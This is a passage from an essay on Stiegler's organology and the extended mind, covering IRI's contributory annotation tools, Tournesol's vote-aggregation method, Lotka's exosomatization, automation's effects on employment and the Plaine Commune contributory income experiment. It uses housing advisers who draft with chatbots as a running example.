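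One response is to change the conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. A device can count as an AI extender even if its user doesn't automatically trust it. The listed dangers are that the user's own ability may waste away, that she may become dependent, and that someone may manipulate her through the device. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further criterion. Otto can maintain his notebook with a pen, but the adviser has no comparable way to repair a language model.

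Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, put the AI system in Otto's place. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When someone asked their "Digital Andy" a question, a program found the passages closest to it in meaning and gave them to a GPT model along with the question. The database resembles Otto's notebook, with two differences. The model already contained a good deal of information about Clark's work and could answer some questions without the database, whereas Otto has no other record of the address. Also, a separate program, rather than the model, started each search. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. The second difference matters less in 2026, since many models now start searches themselves.

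### Where organology differs

Clark and Chalmers start with a person who already has a mind and ask how far it reaches. They accept that evolution and schooling shaped the brain to work with outside supports, but they also describe a basic set of abilities that people carry everywhere. Stiegler rejects this order. Baranzoni explains in *On Bodies and Organs* that, for Stiegler, inside and outside come into being together, so there was never a finished interior for tools to extend. In *Desire and Knowledge*, Stiegler writes that without its outside memories the brain "is nothing at all". That is an exaggeration, because babies perceive and remember before anyone teaches them to use a tool. But his approach suits people who, unlike Otto, are not replacing an ability they lost. A new adviser who has drafted with a chatbot since her first day, for example, has no earlier ability to extend.

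Hutchins is closer to Stiegler when he writes that people create their cognitive powers by creating the environments in which they use them. Both men also accuse cognitive scientists of forgetting that the computer is a tool. Hutchins explains the mistake more precisely. He says researchers took a system that people had built for manipulating written symbols and used it as a model of how the mind works inside the head.

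Institutions hardly appear in Otto's story. He has no employer, and nobody taught him to keep a notebook or checks what he writes in it. On the navy ship Hutchins studied, rank, regulations and training determine who sees which number. Someone who studied the charity the same way would follow a letter from the tenant's complaint to the landlord's desk and note who could catch a mistake on the way. If trainees used to write first drafts for senior advisers to correct, the chatbot may have removed the step in which trainees learned to become senior advisers. Stiegler has no method as good as this for finding out what goes on in an office.

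Hutchins says less about how the larger arrangement came to exist. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, objects in the same symposium that Hutchins treats the landmarks as simply part of the world. He notes that some stand where they do because of the map, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers is responsible for both those landmarks and the map. Organology includes this wider history, so an organological study of the charity would also cover why it bought the chatbot and whether the savings came with larger caseloads.

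The theories differ most over harm. Clark and Chalmers note that removing the outside part of a system lowers a person's competence, as removing part of the brain would, and suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Their view explains why it would be wrong to take Otto's notebook away. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, reject moral arguments for counting tools as parts of the mind. Stiegler is concerned with a different harm, which happens while the tool is working. Like the doctor with a flawless scribe, the adviser may lose a skill.

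Several critics have noticed this gap. Aagaard (2020) accuses researchers on extended and distributed cognition of a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and technology always cooperate. UnHerd's *Is your smartphone making you stupid?* (2025) makes the complaint more bluntly, quoting Chalmers's remark that parts of his iPhone had become parts of him. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Theories and Social Harm*, James Williams argued in 2016 that the extended mind model misses damage that appears only later. Loock, in *The Extracted Mind*, suggests that advanced tools may extract skills from people instead of extending them, which is very close to proletarianization. The omission isn't permanent, since van Grunsven (2024) describes others in the field who now study surroundings that harm people. Hutchins's approach could also reveal that a team had stopped training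 its successors, but it gives no reason to regret this if a machine keeps the ship safe. Stiegler gives a reason, because he values the knowledge itself as well as the result it produces.

Otto owns his notebook and wrote every entry in it, whereas the adviser's chatbot belongs to a company that can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the version she is used to. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the company may control part of her mind, and an update she didn't ask for could be a kind of interference with her person. But the same reasoning could lead her to demand only that the company keep the service running, which would leave her just as dependent on it. Stiegler's argument applies even if the chatbot isn't part of anyone's mind. If most housing advisers draft with the same few models, the companies that own those models influence what the profession expects in a good letter.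 An adviser can't change that alone by checking her own drafts carefully. She and her colleagues would need some say in how the tool works and what it stores.

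## Annotation tools and contributory platforms, 1993 to 2026

Stiegler had been building software to try to give people this kind of say since long before chatbots. He and his colleagues call a tool contributory when its users help produce knowledge and set the rules. People who merely browse a website also take part, by leaving traces that its owner can analyse and sell, but this does not make the site contributory. *Bifurcate*, a collective book that Stiegler edited in 2020, contrasts those traces with editing Wikipedia, reviewing a film or writing a blog.

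### From the national library to IRI

In the early 1990s, while France was building a new national library, Stiegler worked on a computer-assisted reading station for scholars who wanted to annotate digitised texts. *Bifurcate* traces the theory behind all the later tools to a 1993 prototype of this station. It dates the first trials at IRCAM to 2001, a year before Stiegler became director there.

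IRI continued the work from 2006 with a tool for each medium. It lists Lignes de temps ("timelines") for film and video, IconoLab for photographs, and Hypothesis, an existing open-source program that it adapted, for texts. In IconoLab, users tag parts of an image and, according to IRI, help check the tags for relevance and reliability. For example, someone might tag the dog in a portrait as a symbol of fidelity, and another user might find the tag relevant but doubt that the painter intended the symbolism.

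The dates of the note-taking tools are less certain. *Bifurcate* dates the first version, in Lignes de temps, to 2009. It dates Polemic Tweet, which indexed the video of an event by the audience's tweets, to 2010, and IRI Notes to 2018. But IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2016* already lists a tool that synchronises seminar notes with a recording, so 2018 is probably when IRI finished or renamed that tool.

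That tool came out of Epistémè, a research project that began in earnest in January 2015 and studied scientific instruments in astrophysics and history. Telescopes produce so much data that astronomers rely on software to reduce it to maps and images. Astronomers who cannot follow what the software does lose part of their knowledge of the observation, which is a form of proletarianization. IRI proposed adding annotation tools at every step of this process so that researchers could examine and question it.

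### How the note-taking protocol works

*Bifurcate* describes three stages:

1. Before a lecture, the organisers tell the audience that they will publish everyone's notes together with the recording.

2. During the lecture, people type their notes and mark each one, by colour, as important, a comment, a problem or a keyword.

3. Afterwards the notes become an index. A reader can go straight to the passage a note refers to, or search the recording for a word that appears in the notes.

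Contributors can tidy their notes before publishing them, and IRI compares the tidied notes to footnotes for the video. A group can then use the notes to write a shared summary or glossary.

Suppose six trainee housing advisers use the system at a lecture on disputes with landlords. At minute 12 the lecturer says advisers should read the tenancy agreement before giving advice, and five trainees mark this as important. At minute 27 she says tenants should keep paying the full rent even if the landlord refuses to make repairs. Three trainees mark this as important, and one of them adds that a tenant in arrears is easier to evict. The other three mark it as a problem, and one of them writes that a family she advised could not afford both the rent and a heater. The timeline shows minute 12 in one colour and minute 27 in two. The trainees can adopt the advice about tenancy agreements as common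 practice and discuss the advice about rent at their next meeting.

By contrast, if all six trainees replayed minute 27 of the same lecture, a recommender that predicts clicks would count six signs of interest and perhaps offer all of them similar clips. A replay doesn't show whether the viewer agreed, and the recommender isn't designed to bring the two sides together unless that produces more clicks.

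However, the tags show less than *Bifurcate* suggests. A trainee may mark a statement as important because she thinks it is dangerously wrong, and "problem" can mean either "I disagree" or "I don't understand". Somebody still has to read the notes, which becomes impossible if the group grows from six people to six thousand. A language model could now sort thousands of notes by position and summarise them. But if the trainees read only the summary, they would skip the comparison of views that the protocol is meant to make them practise.

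There is little evidence on whether any of this helps people learn. IRI's descriptions of its tools give no user numbers or test results, and *Bifurcate* concedes that such work remains marginal beside the dominant platforms. A trial would not be difficult. Half of a class could take tagged notes for publication while the other half took private ones, and both halves could sit the same test a month later.

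### A social network built on groups

The philosopher Yuk Hui and the computer scientist Harry Halpin wanted to apply similar ideas to a whole social network. As *Bifurcate* summarises their argument, Facebook follows the "social graphs" of the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno, who drew people as points and their relationships as lines. Such a network starts with individuals, who all fill in the same kind of profile, and the software uses each person's data to predict what that person will do. Hui and Halpin start instead with groups and their shared projects. They took this from Simondon, who held that people change only together with a group and its surroundings.

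On such a network, the housing advisers might form a group to write a guide for tenants. The software would compare their annotations with those of other groups, and could suggest a debate if another charity read the same clause of the law differently. The advisers would decide how to share and publish their work, and they could change the tags, for instance by splitting "problem" into its two meanings. They would also help design the software.

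Facebook also has groups whose members can agree on rules of conduct, but the company decides how to rank posts and what data to keep. Control over the software therefore matters more to the proposal than starting with groups. The suggested debates matter as well, because a like-minded group would have few disagreements to display. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* repeats the proposal almost word for word from the 2020 book, as part of a call for a new web, but describes no working network built on it.

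### TraduXio and the most probable translation

In *Bifurcate*, the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil describes Google Translate as a machine that finds the statistically average translation in its data. A human translator looks for the best translation in a particular context, and sometimes coins a word or explains a phrase instead. Translation software also tended to use English as an intermediate language. A 2015 article on this problem by Frédéric Kaplan and Dana Kianfar takes its title from "Il pleut des chats et des chiens", a word-for-word French translation of the English idiom "it's raining cats and dogs".

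TraduXio, which Yuliya Goncharova and Philippe Lacour presented in 2011, is an online environment where literary translators can work on a text together and compare several versions side by side, so an unusual translation stays visible next to the common one. *Bifurcate* gives no figures for TraduXio's use.

Montévil's description no longer fits the best software, since a language model in 2026 can explain an idiom, offer five translations of it and coin a word on request. A better argument for TraduXio is that translators exercise their judgement when they have to compare versions and defend their choices, but not when they accept a fluent first answer.

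### Wikipedia

Alombert gives two examples of contributory technology that people already use, Wikipedia and the video recommender Tournesol. She also calls them "hermeneutic", meaning that they leave room for judgement, differing interpretations and collective deliberation.

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the site keeps the earlier versions. Editors argue about changes on each article's discussion page, under rules they largely wrote themselves. They also run programs that undo obvious vandalism, and people can reverse those programs' edits. In Alombert's view, readers can trust the result because editors have debated it openly, and knowledge can develop because the text remains open to correction. She contrasts this with ChatGPT, whose users type a request and receive an answer without being able to understand or change how the system works.

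Wikipedia is the strongest evidence that a contributory platform can become large, with more than seven million articles in English alone. It has also done fairly well in tests of accuracy. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 pairs of science articles, and they found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which disputed the method. But most readers never edit, so they get reliable information without necessarily getting the practice in judgement that Stiegler cared about.

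Alombert accepts that Wikipedia has many problems, including funding. AI companies make heavy use of its text and may be drawing away the readers and editors who maintain it. IRI wants large technology firms to help pay for the encyclopedia, and points to Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells services for configuring the data while the data stays free.

### Tournesol's votes

On Tournesol ("sunflower"), people judge which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang leads the association that runs it. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a browser extension that displays videos' scores on YouTube, and a list of recommendations that users can adjust by giving some quality criteria more weight. The September 2024 version of *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the present scoring method, which has to work even though anyone can open one account or hundreds.

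1. **Trust.** The platform first trusts people whose email addresses are hard to obtain in bulk. An address at the World Health Organization counts, while one from a free provider does not. Trusted users can vouch for others, but someone with full trust who vouches for n people passes only 0.8/(5 + n) directly to each. One friend would receive 0.13, and a thousand fake accounts would receive just under 0.8 between them.

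2. **Voting rights.** A fully trusted user has one vote on each video she has compared publicly, and half a vote if she did so privately. Untrusted users also count, because Tournesol's users asked for this. Together, however, the extra weight they receive on a video cannot exceed two votes plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If a video has 30 trusted votes, the limit is five, whether ten newcomers share them or 5,000 fake accounts do.

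3. **Comparison.** A user chooses two videos and moves a slider between −10 and 10 to show which she would recommend more widely, and how strongly. An algorithm turns all her comparisons into a score for each video, much as chess ratings are calculated from games.

4. **Scaling.** Some people rate only excellent videos and others only bad ones, so their scores are not directly comparable. The algorithm adjusts them to a common scale, using up to 100 of the most active users with sufficient trust as a reference.

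5. **Aggregation.** A video's overall score is roughly the 20% quantile of its users' scores, the level below which a fifth of the votes fall. At this stage one full vote can move the score by at most 0.1. The site then converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100.

The choice of quantile matters most. Suppose 200 trusted people score two videos. For the first, 120 people give a 3 and 80 give a −1, while everyone gives the second a 1. The first video has the higher average (1.4) and median (3). But Tournesol compares their 20% quantiles, which are −1 for the first and 1 for the second, so it recommends the second. Hoang and colleagues chose this rule to favour videos that most people consider good over videos that half the community loves and the other half detests.

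The same rule lets a minority of little more than a fifth hold down the score of an accurate video, such as one about vaccines, because they dislike its conclusion. It also hides the disagreement that IRI's timeline was designed to show, since the viewer sees a single number. Researchers can examine the comparisons that users publish, but those users vote separately and don't have to answer one another. Tournesol therefore allows judgement, as Alombert says, but much less deliberation than Wikipedia does.

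By September 2024, a year after the new method went live, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons, or about 19 each. These covered more than 35,000 videos, a tiny share of those on YouTube. Hoang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, some of whom tried to reverse the ranking. The scores became more accurate as the share of honest users rose. Strict limits on each user's influence protected the scores against attack, but looser limits gave better results when most users were honest. The team didn't survey real users, although several active ones welcomed the change. The simulations also can't show whether people who follow Tournesol's recommendations become better informed.

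### IRI and language models

IRI has been wary of using AI in its own projects. Its *Rapport d'activités* for 2024 warns that software becomes less varied when a few platforms use AI to write code, and that favouring whatever is most probable threatens diversity of thought. The following year the institute made "artificial synthesis and human contribution" the theme of all its work, but it says that for now it does not use AI in the workshops where residents redesign their neighbourhoods in a video game.

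IRI's main response to language models is a planned "AI clinic", which would study AI as both an organ and an environment. In group sessions and individual interviews, people would describe changes at work that are too small or gradual to attract attention, such as a habit they have dropped. Researchers would help them turn these accounts into recommendations. IRI scheduled the first workshops for the second half of 2026. It also lists ideas for software, including interfaces that users can adjust and a way to trace an answer to its sources.

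Much of IRI's programming effort goes into écri+, a ten-year project that French universities began in 2018 to assess and improve their students' written French. The developers copied the code of an existing testing platform, PIX, and added their own features, expecting to merge in PIX's improvements as they appeared. After two or three attempts, they found that merging each update meant rewriting much of their own version. In 2025 the project hired two more engineers and IRI began to rebuild the platform. By the end of December, IRI had a working prototype with a login page.

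The écri+ team's experience shows a practical difficulty in Hui and Halpin's proposal. The team had the source code, the right to change it and professional programmers, but still struggled to maintain its own version. A group of housing advisers has no programmers, so a right to redesign its software would be of little use unless someone paid engineers to maintain it.

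## From Lotka's artificial organs to digital automation, 1925 to 2018

In his late work, Stiegler treated difficulties like the écri+ team's as part of a much longer history, which he called exosomatization. In this process, the species produces organs outside the body and comes to depend on them to live. The idea comes from Alfred Lotka, an American mathematical biologist best known for his equations describing predator and prey populations.

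### Tools that outlive their owners

Lotka (1925), in *The Correlating Apparatus*, divides the organs an animal uses to deal with its surroundings into those that take in information, such as eyes, and those that act, such as hands. People have added artificial organs of both kinds. A microscope is an extra eye, and a newspaper press is an extra hand with which six to ten men can print 80,000 copies an hour.

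Artificial organs develop far faster than bodies do. Natural selection needed many millions of years to produce the human eye. People took only about six centuries to get from the first crude spectacles to the cloud chamber, with which the physicist C. T. R. Wilson showed the track of an electron in 1912. Lotka calculates that Wilson had in effect multiplied the power of sight by two hundred billion. That figure is generous, since the chamber shows a trail of droplets and not the electron itself.

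Lotka attributes much of this difference to inheritance. An eye dies with its owner, and the next generation has to grow its own from nearly the same genes, whereas a microscope passes to heirs who can improve it. Knowledge accumulates in the same way. In his Nobel lecture on the atom, Niels Bohr named nearly fifty other researchers, so by Lotka's count anyone who follows the lecture benefits from fifty brains. Stiegler made much the same argument about flints 69 years later.

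Such fast inheritance has a disadvantage. A spider inherits the instinct to use its web along with the ability to spin it, but nobody is born knowing how to use a microscope or when to leave a weapon alone. Natural selection is also too slow to correct the misuse of a new tool. Lotka, who introduced the phrase "exosomatic evolution" in 1945, thought such evolution could take a destructive direction as well as a good one. Krzykawski (2023), in *Egzosomatyzacja lub moment technologiczny antropocenu*, quotes his warning from that year that the devices that extend people's sight and speed their travel can also destroy. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky had expected in 1938 that scientific thought would raise life on Earth to a higher stage, but Lotka noticed, as Krzykawski puts it, that wisdom does not grow with power. People therefore have to learn to guide their artificial organs.

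Several people can also share an artificial organ. Lotka described a patient whose doctor uses a microscope as hiring a pair of powerful eyes. A factory worker on forty dollars a week is in effect paying the employer for the use of extra limbs. Sharing binds people together, but on unequal terms. If a machine is part of the worker's body, whoever owns the machine owns part of the worker, which Lotka called a "refined slavery". He thought some of it unavoidable and expected property law to distribute ownership in the way that best served the general welfare.

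### Scarce minerals and unequal ownership

The Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made Lotka's remarks part of a theory of economic life. Mayumi (2009) identifies two pillars of Georgescu-Roegen's "bioeconomics": exosomatic evolution and the insistence that economic change is irreversible and brings real novelty. Georgescu-Roegen (2017), in *Bioeconomía*, the Spanish translation of an essay from the 1970s, describes economic development as a continuation of biological evolution by other means. The horse took fifty million years to evolve from an animal no bigger than a dog, whereas people became faster than the cheetah by building vehicles.

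Those vehicles made people dependent on materials that no other species needs. Other living things get by on solar energy and some chemicals from soil, air and water. People make most of their artificial organs with minerals from underground, and Georgescu-Roegen thinks the struggle to control these minerals drove the great wars and migrations of history. That claim is too sweeping, but the dependence is clear, and it extends to language models, which need copper, silicon and a great deal of electricity.

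Georgescu-Roegen's account of social conflict starts with production. One person can make a bow, but building a railway takes thousands of people, some of whom plan and supervise while others carry out instructions. Biology does not determine who does which job or who enjoys the result. People are born with their own arms and legs, but one person can own a thousand looms. He therefore asks who will go down the mine, and who will eat caviar and drink champagne. Ant colonies divide labour without a class struggle because ants are born suited to their roles. A guard ant, for example, is born with a flat head that it uses to block the entrance to the nest, and it has no wish to do anything else.

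Georgescu-Roegen concludes that no social scheme can abolish the difference between rulers and ruled, though hard effort can keep it from becoming abusive. His comparison with insects is weaker than he suggests, because honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, which other workers eat. Countries with almost the same machines also differ a good deal in how equally they share the proceeds. Complex artificial organs may make some conflict over ownership likely, but institutions still have a large effect on the outcome.

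Artificial organs are also useless without people who know how to operate them, and Georgescu-Roegen says people inherit this knowledge through tradition. He uses this to explain why American aid rebuilt Europe and Japan after the Second World War but achieved much less in poor countries. Europe and Japan already had the skills and institutions that went with American machinery, whereas research into self-cleaning ovens did nothing for an Indian family that cooked over dried dung. He goes too far when he says that rich countries cannot transplant any such organ to poor ones, since mobile phones later spread quickly through countries with few landlines.

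### Why Stiegler adopted the idea

In *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*, Ross (2021) writes that Stiegler derived exosomatization from his reading of Lotka. Ross adds that the term covers the process *Technics and Time, 1* had mostly described as the emergence of the human, so it is to some extent a renaming of Stiegler's earlier idea.

But the new name brought economics into the theory. In 1994 Stiegler had explained how tools and brains shape each other, but had said little about why people adopt one tool rather than another. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he answers that people select their artificial organs through the economy, and that knowledge supplies the criteria. A hospital makes such a selection when it buys an AI scribe. If its managers count only the minutes saved, they choose without knowing how writing notes helped doctors.

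Lotka's idea also let Stiegler present the deskilling of workers and the degradation of the biosphere as results of one process. *Nanjing Lectures* (Stiegler, 2020) dates the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has altered the whole Earth, to the start of industrialisation some 250 years ago, and treats industrialisation as a new stage of exosomatization. Biennale Warszawa's *What is to be done?* describes Stiegler's books from *Automatic Society* (2015) to *Bifurcate* (2020) as a new approach to political economy, after a middle period in which he mainly criticised consumer capitalism.

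### Three losses of knowledge

*Automatic Society* presents proletarianization as a history with three stages. In each stage, people lose a kind of knowledge to a new kind of recording.

1. In the nineteenth century, factory machines reproduced workers' gestures, and workers lost their know-how, or *savoir-faire*.

2. In the twentieth century, radio and television broadcast the same programmes to millions of people and taught them how to behave as consumers. People lost *savoir-vivre*, the everyday knowledge of how to live that families and neighbours had passed on.

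3. In the twenty-first century, software analyses digital traces faster than anyone can think about them, and scientists, officials and investors lose theoretical knowledge.

The first stage is the best documented, although factories also created skilled trades, such as toolmaking. The second is harder to accept as a general loss, because average scores on intelligence tests rose in most industrial countries during the twentieth century, especially on abstract reasoning. Those tests do not measure whether someone can cook or bring up a child, but the rising scores are hard to reconcile with the "systemic stupidity" that Stiegler thought television had prepared and digital networks had completed.

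For the third stage, Stiegler relies on *The End of Theory*, a 2008 article in *Wired* by the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, who argued that scientists with enough data could use correlations instead of theories. Stiegler thinks bankers had already behaved this way. He reads Alan Greenspan's defence after the financial crash as a claim that nobody can theorise about an automated financial system and that nobody therefore had a duty to act.

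Google Flu Trends tested Anderson's idea that theory had become obsolete. It estimated the spread of influenza from search queries, with little theory of why people search, and in early 2013 it predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as American health officials recorded. The failure showed that theory was not obsolete, and it supports Stiegler's narrower worry that people who stop asking why a correlation holds will not notice when it no longer does.

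Stiegler uses a distinction from Kant to explain what software can take over. The understanding sorts experience into categories, and computers can now do this. Reason decides between interpretations and sometimes invents a new category, as doctors do when they recognise that a group of puzzling patients has an unknown disease. Stiegler insists that no automated system can make such a choice, because it means interrupting a routine and doing something new, which he calls disautomatization. As a claim about what machines can do, this is hard to maintain in 2026, when language models propose hypotheses and argue for them. He also says that a new category becomes knowledge only once peers have discussed and accepted it. A profession that adopted a model's categories without that discussion might get correct answers and still lose the ability to question them.

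He also argues that automated decisions can be made and carried out before anyone has deliberated, because signals in a digital network travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly four million times faster than nerve impulses. But institutions can slow machines down. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, which gives people time to decide what to do.

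### What entropy adds

Stiegler used a standard from thermodynamics to distinguish good artificial organs from harmful ones. He wanted negentropy, the opposite of entropy, to become the criterion of all economic value. But entropy has at least three senses, which can lead to different judgments about the same organ.

In physics, a system's entropy, S, depends on the number of microscopic arrangements, W, that are compatible with what an observer can measure from outside. The formula is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a box contains ten gas molecules, each in either the left or the right half. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has all ten on the left, while 252 have five on each side. Gas spreads out because far more of its possible arrangements are spread out than concentrated. Entropy practically never falls in an isolated system, so recovering the copper from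 millions of discarded phones takes energy.

The biological sense starts with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who argued in 1944 that an organism maintains its order by taking in food and giving off heat and waste, which increases the entropy around it. But low entropy is not enough for life, since a perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy and is not alive. The physicist Francis Bailly and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo therefore proposed a separate quantity, anti-entropy, to describe the organisation of living things, such as their specialised cells and the functions those cells perform together.

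Claude Shannon introduced the informational sense of entropy in 1948. It measures how uncertain someone is about the next message from a source, and its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of message i. If a charity's housing advisers open their letters in eight equally common ways, the entropy of an opening is 3 bits, and it drops to zero if a chatbot leads them all to use the same one.

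Stiegler would call this standardisation an increase in entropy. That matches the gas, which becomes more uniform as its entropy rises, but it contradicts Shannon's formula. Critics can fairly object that he draws analogies between quantities with no common measure, since nobody can add the heat from a data centre to the loss of a skill.

Stiegler admits that measurement is a problem. He says negentropy is always relative to an observer and a place, so what looks entropic from one angle may look negentropic from another. In his account, knowledge is how a group defines what counts as negentropic in its own field. This makes the standard circular, because a profession that has lost its knowledge is badly placed to judge whether a tool is harming it, and thermodynamics provides no independent test.

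Maël Montévil and four colleagues, including Stiegler and Longo, take up the problem in the opening chapter of *Bifurcate*. They use "entropy" to mean the dispersal of energy and matter, and "anti-entropy" to mean the organisation that living things build up over their history, so they don't need to add one to the other. Biennale Warszawa's *The “question concerning technology” and the ordeal of truth* explains another term, "antianthropy", for human societies, which is anti-entropy reconsidered from Lotka's standpoint.

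Montévil has applied the distinction to plants and the insects that pollinate them. Over many generations, the plants in a region have come to flower when their pollinators are active. Warming shifts these dates by different amounts for different species, so some plants no longer flower when their pollinators are active. Only a few of the possible combinations of dates keep the whole community alive, and warming moves the community from one of these towards a more random combination. Entropy is more than a metaphor in this case because an ecologist knows what to count.

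In biology, this answers the charge of confusion, but no one has yet worked out a comparable count for a hospital or a charity. The worries about AI don't depend on such a count, because researchers can test whether advisers still write good letters unaided, or count how many different solutions a profession produces, without calling the loss entropic.

### Infrasomatization

David Berry, a scholar of digital culture, thought that Lotka's division between organs inside and outside the body had become too simple. In *Infrasomatization, the Datanthropocene and the Negantropic University* (Berry, 2018), he added a third term, infrasomatization, for algorithms that serve as infrastructure. A hammer is an organ that one person picks up and puts down. A phone looks similar but increasingly connects its user to vast systems elsewhere, which are always ready for use and difficult to change. Berry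 also distinguished these systems from institutions, although people can build institutions around them or use them to replace existing ones.

Berry argues that society becomes brittle when many of its parts rely on the same systems. Courts, schools and newspapers have traditionally reasoned in different ways, which gave each some independence. If they all adopt the same kind of calculation, he argues, they become dependent on one another. The risk of relying on the same software was clear in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. That incident isn't evidence that judges and teachers have begun to reason alike, however, and Berry offers none.

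Shared infrastructure is also older than Berry's contrast implies. Lotka had already described a telephone caller as hiring a distant ear, and that ear belonged to a company. The new term is still useful because it separates the device a person owns from the system behind it. In the housing adviser's case, the chatbot's maker owns that system.

### Employment and work

Stiegler expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created. Unemployment would rise, people would have less to spend, and companies would have fewer customers for what their machines produced. He concluded that society needed new criteria for sharing the gains from productivity.

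He distinguished work from employment, so he did not want only to save the jobs. Employment is what someone does for a wage, often by following a procedure that someone else designed. Work is activity through which people develop their knowledge and bring something new to what they do. An adviser who approves a chatbot's letters all day is employed but does little work in this sense, while an unpaid contributor to free software works without being employed.

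Stiegler modelled his contributory income, a proposal for paying people to work, on the *intermittents du spectacle*, a French unemployment scheme for performers and film crews that dates from 1936. The scheme supports them between contracts, when they can practise, train and prepare new projects. Stiegler's distinction between work and employment is helpful, but it can make employment sound worse than it is. A job also gives people colleagues, a place in society and, often, someone to learn from.

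The best-known forecasts of the time were alarming. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs computers might be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. The following year the consultancy Roland Berger warned that France could lose three million jobs to automation by 2025. Neither country had mass unemployment in 2025. French unemployment fell from about 10% in 2015 to about 8% at the end of 2025, and more people had jobs than ten years earlier. American unemployment stayed below 5% throughout 2025.

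Studies of how language models affect employment have found more change among people starting their careers than in the workforce as a whole. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, using records up to 2024, and ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. The same year Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, they found that employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they did find tentative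 signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

AI may not explain all of this, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which reduces that problem but does not eliminate it. If the pattern holds, it matters more to organology than its size suggests, because professions train their future experts by hiring beginners.

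Researchers cannot use employment figures to test Stiegler's other claim, that people may keep their jobs and lose their work, because labour surveys put an adviser who writes her own letters in the same category as one who approves a chatbot's drafts.

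## The contributory economy experiment in Plaine Commune, from 2016

Stiegler's answer to automation was to pay people for work that employers do not buy, and from 2016 IRI tried to arrange this in Plaine Commune, a group of towns just north of Paris with about 430,000 inhabitants. The *Bilan 2019* lists nine towns, though Pierrefitte-sur-Seine has since merged with Saint-Denis. In the *Contrat de ville 2015*, the local authority and the French state promised to halve the gap in human development between the area and the Paris region by 2020. They measured human development by life expectancy, household income and the share of people who had left school with a qualification. This index therefore left out the skills residents had without a diploma, which IRI wanted to build on.

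### The minister's letter and the ten-year plan

IRI began interviewing people in the area in February 2016. Its *Synthèse de l'enquête* (2016) groups these first interviews under three themes: work and automation, education, and the role of public authorities. In May, Emmanuel Macron, then minister for the economy and industry, sent a mission letter to Patrick Braouezec, the president of Plaine Commune. According to IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017*, the letter concerned a pilot "contributory learning territory" that Plaine Commune would set up with IRI.

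The research ministry provided temporary funding, and IRI recruited doctoral candidates from several disciplines. But public money for their theses did not follow. The project continued in 2018 through a national investment programme managed by the Caisse des Dépôts, a public bank, while the telecoms company Orange worked with IRI on a data platform. The plan had three phases:

1. Two years of preparation, ending with a law to permit the experiment.
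2. Four years in which a legal exemption would allow the organisers to pay contributory incomes.
3. Four years in which they would extend the scheme and bring it to normal running.

If the plan had stayed on schedule from 2016, its last phase would have ended in 2026. The legal exemption was never granted, and in its report for 2025 IRI still says that parents in its workshops "should" receive the income.

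### How contributory income would work

*Bifurcate* defines contributory income as pay for work outside employment. Its main condition comes from the French scheme for performers and film crews, who keep their right to an allowance only if they do at least 507 hours of paid work in the qualifying period. Residents would have a right to contributory income at the start but, unlike with a universal income, would have to renew that right by taking temporary jobs in which other people benefited from what they had learned.

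IRI calls the learning that the income would fund "capacitation". Job training teaches skills defined in advance, whereas in capacitation people develop abilities together and change the knowledge they practise. For example, parents capacitate themselves when they work out together how to calm a toddler in a waiting room without a phone and then teach others, whereas a parent who memorises official advice on screen time acquires a skill.

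A local institute would manage the scheme. In 2017 IRI had not decided whether the institute should be a fund, an agency, a cooperative or a mutual society, but planned for it to raise the money, pay the income and look for new activities to support. The institute would also run a website where members agreed on indicators of value, and keep accounts that recorded the area's knowledge as well as its finances. The first sectors were to be child care, food, recycling, construction, car repair and energy.

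Suppose that Nadia, a mother in Saint-Denis, joins a group on small children and screens. The figures here are invented. For 37 weeks she attends workshops and helps other parents, and the institute pays her €300 a week, or €11,100. For the other 15 weeks two nurseries employ her to run sessions for families, at €15 an hour for 35 hours a week. She earns €7,875 from this, for a yearly income of €18,975. Her 525 hours of employment are enough to renew her right to the institute's payments. If the nurseries had employed her for only 12 weeks, she would have worked 420 hours and lost that right, regardless of how much she had learned.

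The threshold stops the institute from paying indefinitely for learning that nobody uses, but it also makes Nadia depend on employers, in a scheme meant for places where employment is getting scarcer. The scheme would also be expensive. At these invented rates, a thousand people like Nadia would cost the institute €11.1 million a year before it paid its own staff. IRI expected the organisations that joined the scheme to share this cost, so it needed members who valued the residents' knowledge enough to pay both while people learned and when they hired them.

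### The method of contributory research

IRI calls its way of setting up such activities "contributory research". Academics and residents study a local problem together and try out solutions, in four stages:

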